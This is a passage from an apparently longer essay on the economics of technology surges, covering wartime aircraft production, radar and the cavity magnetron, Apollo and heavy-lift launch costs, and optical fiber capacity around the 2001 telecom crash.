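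That peak came when the factory was busy, so idle workers can't explain it. Benkard attributes the rise partly to layoffs. Lockheed often could not rehire the people it had let go, and union rules let senior employees move into vacant jobs, so a single opening could put as many as ten people into unfamiliar positions. Lockheed had also introduced a version with a shorter fuselage, and experience with earlier versions carried over to it only partly.

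Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot very much. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* describes how they compared costs before and after strikes at Lockheed and at the maker of the MD-80 airliner. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly returned to normal, apparently because the managers had stayed and still knew how to build the planes. But a strike lasts weeks or months, and most of the workers come back. When a war ends, the factory may close or switch to another product and lose its managers too. Strikes are therefore weak evidence of what happens after a surge when nobody renews the contracts.

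### Aircraft and factories after 1945

Wartime orders stopped suddenly. American factories made nearly 100,000 aircraft in 1944 but fewer than 2,000 military ones in 1946. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the country built around 60,000 planes before the war and 300,000 during it. Even if Wright's law applied to aircraft as a single product, adding 2,000 a year to that total would have lowered their cost by only about 0.2% a year.

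What workers learned during the war was mostly specific to one product, and the United States stopped making most of these products when the war ended or earlier. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, argues that this is why wartime learning had so little lasting economic benefit.

New models caused the same problem during the war. Field describes a factory that builds B-24 bombers at falling cost, shuts down to change its machine tools and then starts on the B-29. The first B-29s are far more expensive, and then their cost falls too. Costs are falling at almost any moment, yet the last bomber may still cost more than the first. Over their production runs, B-29s in fact averaged about three times the price of B-24s. Part of the higher price paid for a better aircraft, since B-29s flew farther, carried more and had pressurized cabins, but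 there was no civilian market to show whether one B-29 was worth three B-24s.

Field finds that total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, fell 1.4% a year across American manufacturing between 1941 and 1948, after rising 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. By 1948, it was about 9% below its 1941 level and 27% below where the earlier trend would have taken it. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates a steeper decline of 5.1% a year between 1941 and 1945, though controlled prices make productivity in those years hard to measure.

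The comparison of 1941 with 1948 is more reliable, since both were essentially peacetime years. Output per hour hardly changed between them, so the fall in productivity does not mean that workers had become worse at their jobs. Productivity fell largely because the stock of factories and equipment grew 6.75% a year without a matching rise in output, and much of that equipment was specialized for weapons that no one was ordering anymore. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced that productivity fell at all, but Field's point about product-specific learning does not depend on that decline.

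Ilzetzki found that plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, but only if they had been running close to capacity. This suggests that some of the know-how gained from looking for better ways to build aircraft lasted after production ended.

Aircraft performance followed a different path from production. A German propeller plane set the official world speed record of 469 miles per hour in 1939. A British jet, the Gloster Meteor, raised it to 606 in November 1945, an American F-86 Sabre reached 671 in 1948, and another British jet reached 1,132 in 1956. The record rose about 4% a year from 1939 to 1945 and 6% a year over the next decade, when far fewer aircraft were being built. Jets were expensive, and a Sabre cost several times as much as a wartime P-51 Mustang. Propeller planes had almost stopped getting faster. Their 1939 record stood for thirty years,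 until a modified American fighter of wartime design beat it by 3%. The jet engine came out of research projects that began before the war and owed little to the experience of building 300,000 aircraft.

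## Wartime radar research and microwave progress after 1945

Radar, like the jet engine, improved in the Second World War mainly through research rather than repeated production. A radar set sends out short pulses of radio waves and times the echoes to measure how far away a ship or aircraft is. Several countries had working sets by 1939, most using wavelengths between half a meter and about ten meters. By 1945, British and American forces also had thousands of microwave sets, which used wavelengths of ten centimeters or less. The United States spent heavily on microwave research for five years and then closed its main laboratory, but the field kept growing for decades. Economists disagree about how much of that growth came from the wartime program and how much from later military funding.

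### Short wavelengths and the shortage of power

An antenna can focus radio waves into a narrow beam only if it is several wavelengths across. The width of the beam in degrees is roughly

$$\theta \approx 70\,\frac{\lambda}{D}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and $D$ is the width of the antenna. A 75-centimeter dish, which fits in the nose of an aircraft, gives a beam about 9 degrees wide at 10 centimeters and 3 degrees wide at 3 centimeters. Britain's first airborne sets worked at 1.5 meters, where a 9-degree beam would take an antenna 11 meters wide. Night fighters instead carried small aerials that sent waves in almost every direction. The ground directly below returned such a strong echo that it hid everything farther away, so a fighter flying at 3 kilometers could see only about 3 kilometers ahead.

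Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood the advantages of microwaves before the war, but they could not generate enough power. The echo from an aircraft weakens with the fourth power of its distance, so doubling a radar's range takes 16 times the power. Ordinary transmitters used triodes, vacuum tubes in which a wire grid controls a stream of electrons. At a wavelength of 10 centimeters, the current has to reverse six billion times a second, and electrons cross the tube too slowly to keep up. In the 1930s, American companies built tiny triodes with narrower gaps to shorten the crossing, but their power stayed low (Brittain, 1985, *The magnetron and the beginnings of the microwave age*). *The Magnetron as a Generator of Centimeter Waves* (Fisk, Hagstrum and Hartman, 1946) describes an advanced radar at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the summer of 1940 that used a pair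 of triodes, which gave 2 kilowatts at 43 centimeters and wore out quickly.

### The cavity magnetron

A magnetron uses the time electrons take to travel. Electrons leave a hot cathode at the center of a hollow copper block. A high voltage pulls them outward while a magnetic field bends their paths into loops around the cathode. In a cavity magnetron, the block has a ring of round cavities, each connected to the central space by a slot. Electrons sweeping past the slots make the cavities resonate, much as air blown across a bottle makes it sound. Electrons that pass a slot at the right moment give up energy to the oscillation and drift outward to the copper, while the others return to the cathode. Those giving up energy bunch into rotating spokes that transfer it to one cavity after another. Because the size of the cavities sets the wavelength and the thick copper carries away heat, the tube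 can produce short waves at high power.

The American engineer Albert Hull had invented a simpler magnetron in 1916, and researchers in at least twelve countries had studied such tubes by 1939. The tubes produced very little power at short wavelengths. One that the US Army tested in 1934 gave 2.5 watts at 9 centimeters, and the Army gave up on microwave radar two years later because it had no tube that was powerful enough.

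John Randall and Harry Boot of the University of Birmingham first ran a cavity magnetron on February 21, 1940. Brittain puts its output at about 400 watts, although Eric Megaw, an engineer who saw the work a few weeks later, recalled 150. Megaw's laboratory at Britain's General Electric Company in Wembley turned the bulky experiment into a tube light enough for aircraft. Megaw (1946), in *The High-Power Pulsed Magnetron*, describes replacing a large electromagnet with a six-pound permanent magnet and fitting a wide, oxide-coated cathode. French engineers had developed the cathode for a different magnetron, which they brought to Wembley two days before Germany invaded France. The new tube produced 1 kilowatt in short pulses on June 29 and 10 kilowatts within two weeks. A design that Megaw's group finished in September reached 100 kilowatts.

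The cavity magnetron, which made microwave radar practical, came before the large spending. The war and a British navy contract made the work urgent, but a few small groups completed it in less than a year. An American had patented a similar ring of cavities in 1936, though without a good way to draw power out of it, and two Soviet engineers reported a cavity magnetron in 1940 that produced 300 watts at a wavelength of about 10 centimeters. Since others were this close, a powerful cavity magnetron would probably have arrived within a few more years without the war.

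### The Radiation Laboratory

A British mission led by the scientist Henry Tizard took a cavity magnetron to the United States in the autumn of 1940. At Bell Laboratories on October 6, the magnetron produced about five times the power of the American triodes at a quarter of their wavelength. Within weeks, the government's new National Defense Research Committee set up a laboratory for microwave radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The founders called it the Radiation Laboratory to hide its purpose by suggesting nuclear physics. It had about 30 physicists in December 1940, more than 1,000 employees two years later and 3,897 in August 1945. MIT received $106.8 million in wartime research contracts, nearly all of it for this laboratory, which closed on December 31, 1945.

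The money came mainly from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which absorbed the committee in 1941. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that OSRD's yearly budget grew from $6.2 million in 1940–41 to $39.6 million and then $142.5 million. By 1946, the agency had spent $536 million on research from atomic fission to penicillin. It supported work on more than 100 radar systems. The armed forces bought over $3 billion worth of radar, nearly half of it designed at the Radiation Laboratory.

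The table shows the output of the most powerful tubes at wavelengths near 10 centimeters. The later rows include klystrons, another kind of microwave tube, in which electrons bunch together along a straight beam.

| Date | Tube | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1934 | American magnetron without cavities | 2.5 watts, continuous |
| February 1940 | First cavity magnetron, Birmingham | 150–400 watts, continuous |
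| June 1940 | First pulsed version, Wembley | 1 kilowatt |
| July 1940 | The same tube with a stronger magnet | 10 kilowatts |
| Late 1940 | Wembley's next design | 100 kilowatts |
| 1943 | British magnetrons | nearly 1 megawatt |
| Early 1946 | Best Allied magnetrons | 3 megawatts |
| Early 1950s | Stanford klystron | about 30 megawatts |
| Mid-1980s | Stanford klystron | about 65 megawatts |

The figures from June 1940 onward are peak power. A typical radar magnetron emitted a thousand pulses a second, each lasting a millionth of a second, so its average output was a thousandth of its peak.

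Peak power rose 100-fold in the second half of 1940, when the Radiation Laboratory barely existed. Over the next five years, with thousands of people working on radar in both countries, it rose another 30-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year. The first gain roughly tripled radar range, and the second slightly more than doubled it.

The shortest wavelength a magnetron could produce hardly changed between 1936 and 1946. Two physicists at the University of Michigan had reached 0.64 centimeters by 1936, and the practical limit ten years later was about 0.5. But Fisk and colleagues report that magnetrons could by then deliver 100 kilowatts at 1 centimeter, and that engineers could tune them and make them shock-resistant and reliably long-lasting.

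Power rose much more slowly after the war. *Tube Research and Development*, by Martin, Lawton and colleagues, describes a magnetron at MIT that began to spark whenever they tried to push it past 3 megawatts. Physicists at Stanford reached ten times that power with klystrons, which they needed for particle accelerators. Even so, growth averaged only about 8% a year over the forty years after 1946. Weak demand probably explains much of the slowdown, since ten times the power increases a radar's range by less than 80%.

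Magnetron power also doesn't measure most of the Radiation Laboratory's work. An aircraft has room for only one dish, so a switch has to shield the delicate receiver from the outgoing pulse and reconnect it within microseconds to catch the echo. The laboratory had such a switch working by January 10, 1941. Its experimental radar for aiming antiaircraft guns followed planes automatically, with typical errors of about 20 yards in range. Another group there developed Loran, a navigation system based on the arrival times of radio signals, which remained in use for decades. These inventions relied on existing physics. James Conant, one of OSRD's leaders, later wrote that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account".

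### People, books and purified crystals

Over its five years, the Radiation Laboratory employed 6,215 people, and by 1945 its staff came from 69 universities and colleges. Most of the scientists went back to universities or into industry, and ten people who had worked there later won Nobel Prizes. MIT kept part of the group together in its Research Laboratory of Electronics, which opened in July 1946. Frederick Terman, who had run a sister laboratory at Harvard that developed ways to jam enemy radar, returned to Stanford as dean of engineering and built up electronics research there.

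Before the laboratory broke up, its members also began writing down what they had learned. McGraw-Hill published the *Radiation Laboratory Series* in 28 volumes between 1947 and 1951, with separate books on magnetrons, antennas, receivers and other parts of a radar. Companies that had never held a wartime contract could now learn the methods from these books, which mattered because the government had kept so much secret. At the height of the war, officials ordered secrecy for more than half of the patent applications in fields such as radar and atomic energy, and in some cases for 90%. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) summarizes research by Gross which found that these orders held back later inventions that could have built on the hidden ones.

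Publication and training help explain why the knowledge gained from radar research survived the end of its program much better than skill in building bombers did. People who knew how to guide, amplify and measure microwaves could also work on telephone networks or physics experiments.

Radar research also improved semiconductor materials. Vacuum tubes were poor detectors of microwaves, so engineers returned to a device from early radio, a fine wire touching a crystal. Impurities made the first crystals behave unpredictably. Chemists and physicists at DuPont, the University of Pennsylvania, Bell Laboratories and elsewhere learned to purify silicon and add controlled traces of other elements, and a group at Purdue University did similar work on germanium. The first transistor, made at Bell Laboratories in December 1947, used the kind of germanium that the Purdue group had developed for radar.

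Other uses followed within a few years:

- **Communications.** In 1951 AT&T completed a chain of microwave towers across the United States that carried telephone calls and television.
- **Spectroscopy.** Physicists had first measured how ammonia absorbs microwaves in the 1930s, with homemade magnetrons. After the war they could do such work with surplus radar parts. Equipment for 1.25 centimeters was especially easy to get, because water vapor absorbs that wavelength and had made it disappointing for radar.
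- **Masers.** Charles Townes, who had designed radar for bombers at Bell Laboratories, used ammonia at this same wavelength to build the first maser in 1954. A maser amplifies microwaves with energy stored in molecules, and the laser later applied the same principle to light.
- **Radio astronomy.** Harold Ewen and Edward Purcell, a former group leader at the Radiation Laboratory, detected the 21-centimeter signal of hydrogen in space in 1951. A Dutch team found it about six weeks later with an old German radar antenna.

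Wartime equipment and training sped up this work, though nobody can say by how many years. The Dutch result suggests that the hydrogen discovery, at least, did not depend on the American laboratory.

### Patents around the wartime contractors

The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat measured the aftereffects more systematically. They studied all of OSRD's research, linking the records of more than 2,200 contracts to American and foreign patents. They then compared counties and technology areas where OSRD-funded research was concentrated with those that had less, before, during and after the war.

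Patenting in the heavily funded places and fields jumped during the war, fell back to its earlier level when the war ended, and then rose for decades, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020). An economist looking at patent counts in the late 1940s could easily have missed the surge's lasting effect. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, trace the effects until at least the 1970s. In communications and electronics manufacturing, having twice as many OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60% to 65% more local employment in the 1970s.

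Gross and Sampat attribute this persistence to agglomeration. A town with many microwave engineers attracts companies that want to hire them, and the companies attract more engineers. The later growth appeared mainly in counties that had already patented heavily in the same fields before the war, so OSRD strengthened existing clusters rather than creating new ones. It had also picked the contractors it expected to deliver the best results fastest, so some of these places might have pulled ahead anyway, even if their patenting had looked ordinary until 1940.

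The comparison with other countries avoids this problem but has others. By 1970, patenting in the technologies that OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher in the United States than in Britain and France. Britain's own large radar program should make the measured American advantage too small, while war damage in both countries could make it too large.

### The military money that continued

Cold War spending could also explain much of the later growth. The Research Laboratory of Electronics ran mainly on military funds from the start, and in 1951 MIT opened Lincoln Laboratory to develop air-defense radar. Federal research spending stayed above its prewar level, rising from about 0.13% of the economy in 1937 to 0.71% in 1953, according to figures the blog Nintil compares from different sources. If the contracts of the 1950s went to the same places as those of the 1940s, an estimate of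 OSRD's effect based on comparing counties would also include the effect of the later contracts.

Gross and Sampat found that the lasting effects do not seem to be larger where postwar inventors had more government-funded patents, though they call this evidence preliminary. It is also incomplete, because the military supported electronics by buying finished equipment as well as by paying for research. A company that sold radar sets to the Air Force could use the profits for its own research, and the resulting patents would not count as government-funded. Gross and Sampat themselves write that the radar program left behind a crucial "anchor customer," the military.

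Demand for the wartime program's products continued after the program ended. The later history of microwave technology is therefore better evidence of what happens when a surge gives way to steady, high spending than of what happens when funding disappears.

### Wartime research and economic growth

Nintil argues that wartime research did little for American growth and may have harmed it, because military projects took scientists and engineers away from civilian ones and most of what they learned was of little use outside weapons. Extra research money may also have raised salaries more than output. The blog points out that batteries, car engines and electric lighting show no clear acceleration around the war.

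It also relies on Field's estimates for the whole economy, in which total factor productivity grew 3% a year from 1929 to 1941 and 2.01% a year from 1941 to 1948. Robert Gordon, who argues that industry learned to work more efficiently because of the war, estimates 1.82% and 3.39% for the same periods. Nintil gives an 80% probability that Field is broadly right.

Neither estimate is strong evidence about OSRD's effect, because its research was too small to move national figures so soon. Even if every dollar of its $536 million had raised the country's yearly output by a dollar by 1948, which would be an extraordinary return, the gain would come to only 0.2% of the economy. That is about 0.03 percentage points of growth a year, while Field's and Gordon's estimates differ by nearly 1.4 points. The patents and jobs in Gross and Sampat's data also appeared mostly after 1948. Batteries and car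 engines are a poor test as well, since OSRD's largest programs were in other fields, such as radar and rockets.

The objection about diverted scientists is harder to answer. By October 1941, OSRD's projects had already involved 78% of the country's leading physicists and 52% of its leading chemists. Gross and Sampat compare places and fields that received a lot of money with those that received less. If researchers moved from the second group to the first, the gap would widen even if the country produced no more inventions in total. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the war changed where and in which fields Americans invented than that it made them more inventive overall.

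## The Apollo program and the long stall in heavy-lift launch

Unlike microwave engineers, who still had military customers after 1945, the companies that built the Saturn V Moon rocket had one customer with one goal, the American space agency NASA. In August 1968, eleven months before the first landing, NASA decided to order no more Saturn Vs. No rocket of similar lifting power entered regular service for the next fifty years, and the average cost of reaching orbit stopped falling for about twenty years.

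### The rise and fall of the budget

For a long time nobody knew exactly what Apollo had cost. Published totals ranged from $19.4 billion to $25.4 billion, and a popular year-by-year table listed no spending on the Saturn I rocket before 1964, although it first flew in 1961. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the figures from NASA's yearly budget requests, each of which also lists the agency's commitments from two years earlier. The low totals had left out buildings, salaries and other overhead.

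Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to Dreier's results in The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* The Saturn V accounted for $6.6 billion of the unadjusted total. Apollo's funding rose tenfold in its first few years and peaked in 1966. The peak was about $42 billion a year in today's money, according to Dreier's (2026) *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*.

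The table gives NASA's whole budget, from Dreier's *Historical NASA Budget Dataset*.

| Fiscal year | Budget (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share of federal spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8.3 | 0.4% |
| 1962 | 27.1 | 1.2% |
| 1964 | 70.1 | 3.5% |
| 1966 | 64.9 | 4.4% |
| 1968 | 52.0 | 2.7% |
| 1969 | 42.9 | 2.3% |
| 1971 | 31.3 | 1.6% |
| 1975 | 23.0 | 1.0% |

The two columns peak in different years because the budget is what Congress approved, while the share is based on what NASA later paid out. The budget had fallen 39% from its peak by fiscal year 1969, which ended three weeks before Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon.

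Some of this decline was normal. Engineers have to design a rocket and build its factories and launch pads before it can fly, so spending on any such project peaks early. NASA spent more than $2.2 billion on new facilities for Apollo, 90% of it before 1966, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. But no project of similar size replaced Apollo as its spending fell.

### Ten thousand times the payload in ten years

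The first American satellite weighed 14 kilograms. Less than ten years later, the Saturn V could put 140 tonnes into low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred kilometers up where most satellites fly. The payloads below are approximate.

| Date | Rocket | Payload to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1958 | Juno I | 14 kilograms |
| February 1962 | Atlas, with a Mercury capsule | 1.4 tonnes |
| November 1963 | Atlas-Centaur | 4 tonnes |
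| January 1964 | Saturn I | 9 tonnes |
| July 1966 | Saturn IB | 20 tonnes |
| November 1967 | Saturn V | up to 140 tonnes |

The figure for the Saturn V is high because it includes the rocket's third stage and the fuel for the trip to the Moon. Without them, the figure is closer to 120 tonnes.

Payload grew by a factor of about 2.6 a year up to the Atlas-Centaur and about 2.5 a year from there to the Saturn V, so Apollo did not steepen the trend. But the early gains were much cheaper for the space program, because they came from putting satellites on missiles that the armed forces had already paid for. By 1963 there were few larger missiles left to adapt. The Air Force's largest rocket, the Titan IIIC, lifted about 13 tonnes in 1965. Without Apollo, payloads would probably have leveled off near that weight.

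The jump came partly from larger engines. The Saturn V had five F-1 engines, each of which produced as much thrust as all eight first-stage engines of the Saturn I. Pressure waves that built up in the burning fuel often destroyed early F-1s. Engineers set off small bombs inside running engines to trigger such waves, and kept changing the plate that sprays in the fuel until the waves died out within a fraction of a second.

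The upper stages burned liquid hydrogen instead of kerosene. The speed a stage can gain is

$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

where $v_e$ is the speed of the exhaust, $m_0$ is the mass at ignition and $m_1$ is the mass left when the fuel runs out. Suppose an upper stage and its payload together weigh 100 tonnes and have to gain 6 kilometers per second. Kerosene exhaust leaves at about 3.0 kilometers per second, so 13.5 tonnes remain at the end. Hydrogen exhaust leaves at about 4.1, and 23 tonnes remain. Hydrogen needs bulkier tanks, so say the empty stage weighs 8 tonnes instead of 6. The payload is then 15 tonnes instead of 7.5. The Saturn V had two hydrogen stages.

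Both technologies predated the surge. The Air Force had asked for an engine like the F-1 in 1955, and work on the first hydrogen engine started in 1958, three years before President Kennedy proposed the Moon landing. Apollo's money sped up development. Boeing, North American and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V at the same time, and NASA constructed a test site in Mississippi and a 36-story assembly building in Florida while the designs were still changing. Engineers usually flew a first stage alone and added the others on later flights, but NASA launched all three stages together on the first flight and put astronauts on the third flight. Dreier argues that the early surge in funding let engineers work on all the problems at once, whereas NASA's current Moon program, Artemis, got about the same amount each year whatever its difficulties.

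### From the Saturn V to Starship

NASA bought fifteen Saturn Vs and flew thirteen. The last to fly launched the Skylab space station in 1973, and the other two became museum pieces. NASA's contractor workforce had already shrunk by about half between 1965 and 1969, and the workers who left took much of their knowledge with them, as at the bomber plants after 1945. The drawings still exist, but when NASA engineers took apart a stored F-1 engine in the early 2010s, they found many adjustments that welders and machinists had made by hand and never written down.

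NASA had hoped to follow Apollo with a permanent space station, bases on the Moon and a flight to Mars. At first, only the Space Shuttle, a partly reusable spaceplane, received funding, and it was a smaller version than NASA wanted.

| First flight | Rocket | Largest payload to low orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Saturn V | 140 tonnes |
| 1981 | Space Shuttle | 27.5 tonnes |
| 1987 | Energia (Soviet Union) | about 100 tonnes |
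| 2018 | Falcon Heavy | 63.8 tonnes |
| 2022 | Space Launch System | about 95 tonnes |
| 2023 | Starship | over 100 tonnes (design) |

The Shuttle was a more powerful rocket than its payload suggests. The spaceplane and its cargo together weighed more than 100 tonnes in orbit, but most of that mass was the spaceplane itself, which returned to Earth. American engineers therefore still knew how to launch heavy loads.

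The Space Launch System (SLS), which NASA built for Artemis, gets its main engines and boosters from the Shuttle. One estimate put its cost by 2019 at nearly $20 billion, CBS News reported in *Apollo 11*, and its first version lifts less than the Saturn V did.

Starship, which belongs to the private company SpaceX, first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, and released 26 communications satellites. One engine on each stage shut down early, and SpaceX ended the flight after about three hours instead of ten, according to Boyle (2026) in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*. The next flight, in November, was meant to return both stages to the launch site for the first time, according to David (2026) in *Starship Flight 15*, but SpaceX called off the booster's catch. The current version is designed to carry more than 100 tonnes when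 SpaceX recovers both stages and about 200 when it recovers neither, according to the blog New Space Economy. Even the higher figure would be only 1.4 times the Saturn V's payload after 59 years, or growth of 0.6% a year.

The stall in heavy-lift launch is an unusually long case of stagnation after a surge, but the total mass going into space has not stagnated. All thirteen Saturn Vs together could lift about 1,800 tonnes. In 2025 alone the world launched about 4,900 tonnes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs could fall more than 90% by 2040*. Much of it went up on SpaceX's Falcon 9, which carries at most 23 tonnes but flew more than 165 times that year.

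### The cost of a kilogram

*From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) provides the best long series on launch costs, covering 4,405 launches by rockets of more than 330 configurations. The series divides the estimated cost of manufacturing each rocket, excluding development, by the most it could carry to low orbit. The average, in 2024 dollars, fell from $87,023 per kilogram in 1960 to about $20,000 in the early 1970s. It rose slightly when the Saturn V retired, hardly changed until the early 1990s, and then fell to $3,868 by 2025.

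They also fitted Wright's law, with cumulative payload capacity in place of cumulative production, and found a learning rate of 21.2%, slightly higher than the 20.2% they cite for solar panels. But solar panels became 99.8% cheaper between 1975 and 2023 and launches only 85.3% cheaper, because solar production doubled far more times. As with most technologies, a steady decline in cost over time fits the launch data nearly as well as Wright's law.

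Terzi and Nicoli split the data at 1989 and found a learning rate of 17% for the Cold War and 44% afterward. They take this as early evidence that competition between states did less for efficiency than later cooperation and private business.

Comparing the gain per doubling makes progress in the 1960s look small, because early doublings come quickly and many occurred in that decade. Average cost fell about 12% per year during the race to the Moon and has fallen about 5% per year since the early 1990s. Even over the whole Cold War, including the stall, it fell by close to 5% per year.

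In *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), NASA engineer Harry Jones reports that launch costs for rockets that first flew between 1970 and 2000 averaged $18,500 per kilogram in 2018 dollars, with no clear trend. He puts the Shuttle at $61,700 and the earlier Saturn V at $5,200. No Western rocket beat the Saturn V's figure until the Falcon 9 in 2010, at $2,700.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Jones enters each type of rocket once, at the date of its first flight, however often it flew. Terzi and Nicoli average over each year's launches, so their series falls when customers move to cheaper existing rockets. Their series can therefore decline in the 1990s while Jones's stays flat. Their average could also be $20,000 in the early 1970s, when the much cheaper Saturn V had just been flying, because the Saturn V made only thirteen flights and so had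 little effect on the average.

Jones's twelvefold gap in cost per kilogram between the Saturn V and the Shuttle is too large, because the Shuttle figure spreads the cost of the whole program, including development, over its flights, while the Saturn V figure covers only the cost of a flight. Spreading the Saturn V's $6.6 billion program cost over thirteen flights gives somewhat under $30,000 per kilogram in Jones's dollars, about half the Shuttle's cost. On flight costs alone, using an estimate of $750 million per Shuttle mission that NASA gave Congress, the gap is about sixfold. The Shuttle was more expensive either way. Jones's Falcon 9 figure is probably too low, because it divides the advertised price of a flight that recovers the booster by the payload of one that doesn't.

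Launch prices do not necessarily follow launch costs. Kim's study of NASA missions found that the agency's price per kilogram rose 2.8% a year after inflation between 1996 and 2024, with no significant change after a new launch company entered in 2016, according to Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025). NASA's science missions are a poor guide to the wider market because they are few, often go far beyond low orbit and need very reliable rockets. Still, SpaceX launches about three-quarters of the world's payload and has little reason to pass on all its savings.

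### Why progress stopped

Lack of money explains the end of the Saturn V, but it explains much less about the decades that followed. From 1975 to 2000 NASA received about $710 billion in 2025 dollars, more than the $584 billion it spent from 1960 to 1973. A cheaper rocket also turned out not to need an Apollo-sized budget. Jones reports that SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 for an estimated $443 million, while NASA's cost model predicted $1.38 billion under traditional contracts.

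For very large rockets, the lack of demand seems to matter most. Once the Moon landings ended, nobody had a 100-tonne payload to launch. Communications satellites weighed a few tonnes, and the world's commercial market had only 25 to 35 launches a year until the 2000s. The Soviet Union also built a very large rocket, Energia, but flew it only twice and abandoned it as the country's finances collapsed and no other customer appeared. Starship has a customer in SpaceX itself, whose Starlink network already has more than 11,000 satellites. By early September 2026, the company had flown 80 Starlink missions that year (Spaceflight Now, 2026), out of a little over 100 launches.

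Demand and cost are hard to separate, though. When launches are expensive, engineers pack as much capability as they can into every kilogram of a satellite, which makes the satellite expensive too. Its owner then wants an extremely reliable rocket, and the extra checking keeps launches expensive. A cheap rocket in 1980 might have created new demand, as Falcon 9 partly did.

The Shuttle made this worse in the United States. NASA planned to put nearly all American payloads on it, which would have spread its fixed costs over dozens of flights a year, but the Shuttle averaged fewer than five. Launch operations alone needed about 10,000 contractors and 1,000 civil servants, whether or not anything flew. But the Shuttle can't explain the stall elsewhere. Europe's Ariane rockets were independent of it, and they still cost $13,000 to $18,000 per kilogram on Jones's figures.

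The remaining explanation for the stall is the habit of launching on national rockets regardless of cost, which Terzi blames in Choi's *Rocket launch costs have dropped 96% since 1960*. The Soviet Proton had been flying since 1965 at roughly $4,000 per kilogram, though Soviet cost figures may not be reliable, but Western governments and most Western companies could not use it. The breakdown by rocket family fits this account. Before 1995, individual rocket families were getting more expensive, and the average cost fell only because payload shifted to cheaper families. Since then, costs within families have also fallen, but the shift to cheaper rockets has still contributed more than improvement within a family, where the learning rate is only about 6%.

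Protected suppliers also had little reason to cut costs. American rocket makers worked mainly for the government, and in 2006 the two largest combined their launch businesses. Su, Yang and Sweeting (2026) call this a "merger-to-monopoly" in *Competition, Procurement and Learning-By-Doing in the Space Launch Industry*. Jones considers the lack of competition the fundamental cause of high prices.

Terzi and Nicoli used a statistical test to date the acceleration to 2010, the year the Falcon 9 first flew. NASA had helped pay for the rocket. Terzi also credits reusable boosters, but SpaceX did not refly one until 2017, so the first gains must have come from elsewhere. Jones points to nine identical engines, parts made in-house and a small workforce. Reuse became important later, and by August 2026 one Falcon booster had flown 37 times.

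### Microchips and contractors' towns

Apollo did more for some other technologies than for rockets. Its guidance computer was among the first to use integrated circuits, which put several transistors on one piece of silicon. In 1963, work on the prototypes used about 60% of all the integrated circuits made in the United States. The average price of an integrated circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to less than $3 in 1968.

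Apollo was only partly responsible for the progress in chips. The Air Force's Minuteman II missile soon became a larger buyer, and chipmakers already had good commercial reasons to improve their product. But early orders at high prices gave them practice, and NASA's demand for reliability forced them to find out why chips failed. The government's share of American output fell from 100% in 1962 to 37% by 1968. Private customers had become the main buyers before Apollo's budget ran out, and chips kept improving.

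In *Moonshot* (2025), Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley used the rivalry with the Soviet Union to identify places that received space contracts for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. Manufacturing output, employment and investment in space-related industries grew there. The gains were about as large as those from other kinds of government spending, so the research itself does not seem to have given local economies any extra benefit.

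## Optical fiber capacity before and after the telecom crash of 2001

In the late 1990s, telephone and Internet companies borrowed heavily to build optical fiber networks that could carry far more data than anyone needed at the time. For about five years, the amount of data that one fiber could carry doubled annually. This growth slowed sharply after the industry crashed in 2001, but fifteen years later the networks' owners were still raising the capacity of old fiber by replacing the equipment at its ends.

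### One amplifier for many wavelengths

An optical fiber is a thin strand of very pure glass that guides light along its core. In the simplest systems, a transmitter sends a pulse of laser light for each 1 and leaves a gap for each 0, billions of times a second. A detector at the far end turns the pulses back into an electrical signal. Fiber loses the least light at an infrared wavelength of about 1.55 micrometers, but even then only about 1% remains after 100 kilometers. Long lines therefore needed repeaters, which converted the light into an electrical signal, restored the pulses and sent them on with another laser.

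A fiber can carry several wavelengths of light at once, each with its own stream of data. Engineers had proposed this method, called wavelength-division multiplexing, well before the 1990s. According to Alferness in *The Evolution of Optical Communications Networks since 1990*, it didn't catch on because every wavelength needed its own repeater at every stop, so it was cheaper to send faster pulses on a single wavelength.

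The optical amplifier removed this cost. It is a length of fiber containing a little erbium. A small laser energizes the erbium atoms, which release the energy as extra light when a signal passes. This light matches the signal, so one amplifier strengthens dozens of wavelengths at once without mixing them, whatever their data rates. A 1,000-kilometer line carrying 40 wavelengths would need 760 repeaters if it had a stop every 50 kilometers, with one repeater per wavelength at each stop. With an amplifier every 100 kilometers, the same line would need nine amplifiers, and adding another 40 wavelengths would mostly require new equipment at the two ends.

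Nearly all of this technology existed before the boom. Researchers developed practical erbium amplifiers in the late 1980s. In 1993 a group at Bell Labs found that joining fibers that distort light in opposite ways kept pulses from spreading without making neighboring wavelengths interfere. By early 1996 three laboratories had sent a terabit (a trillion bits) per second through a single fiber. The first commercial systems reached the market the same year, according to Hecht's *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference*. Dunay's *Demand for DWDM components keeps rising* reports that AT&T installed an eight-wavelength system in March 1996 and had more than 1,200 systems by the end of 1998.

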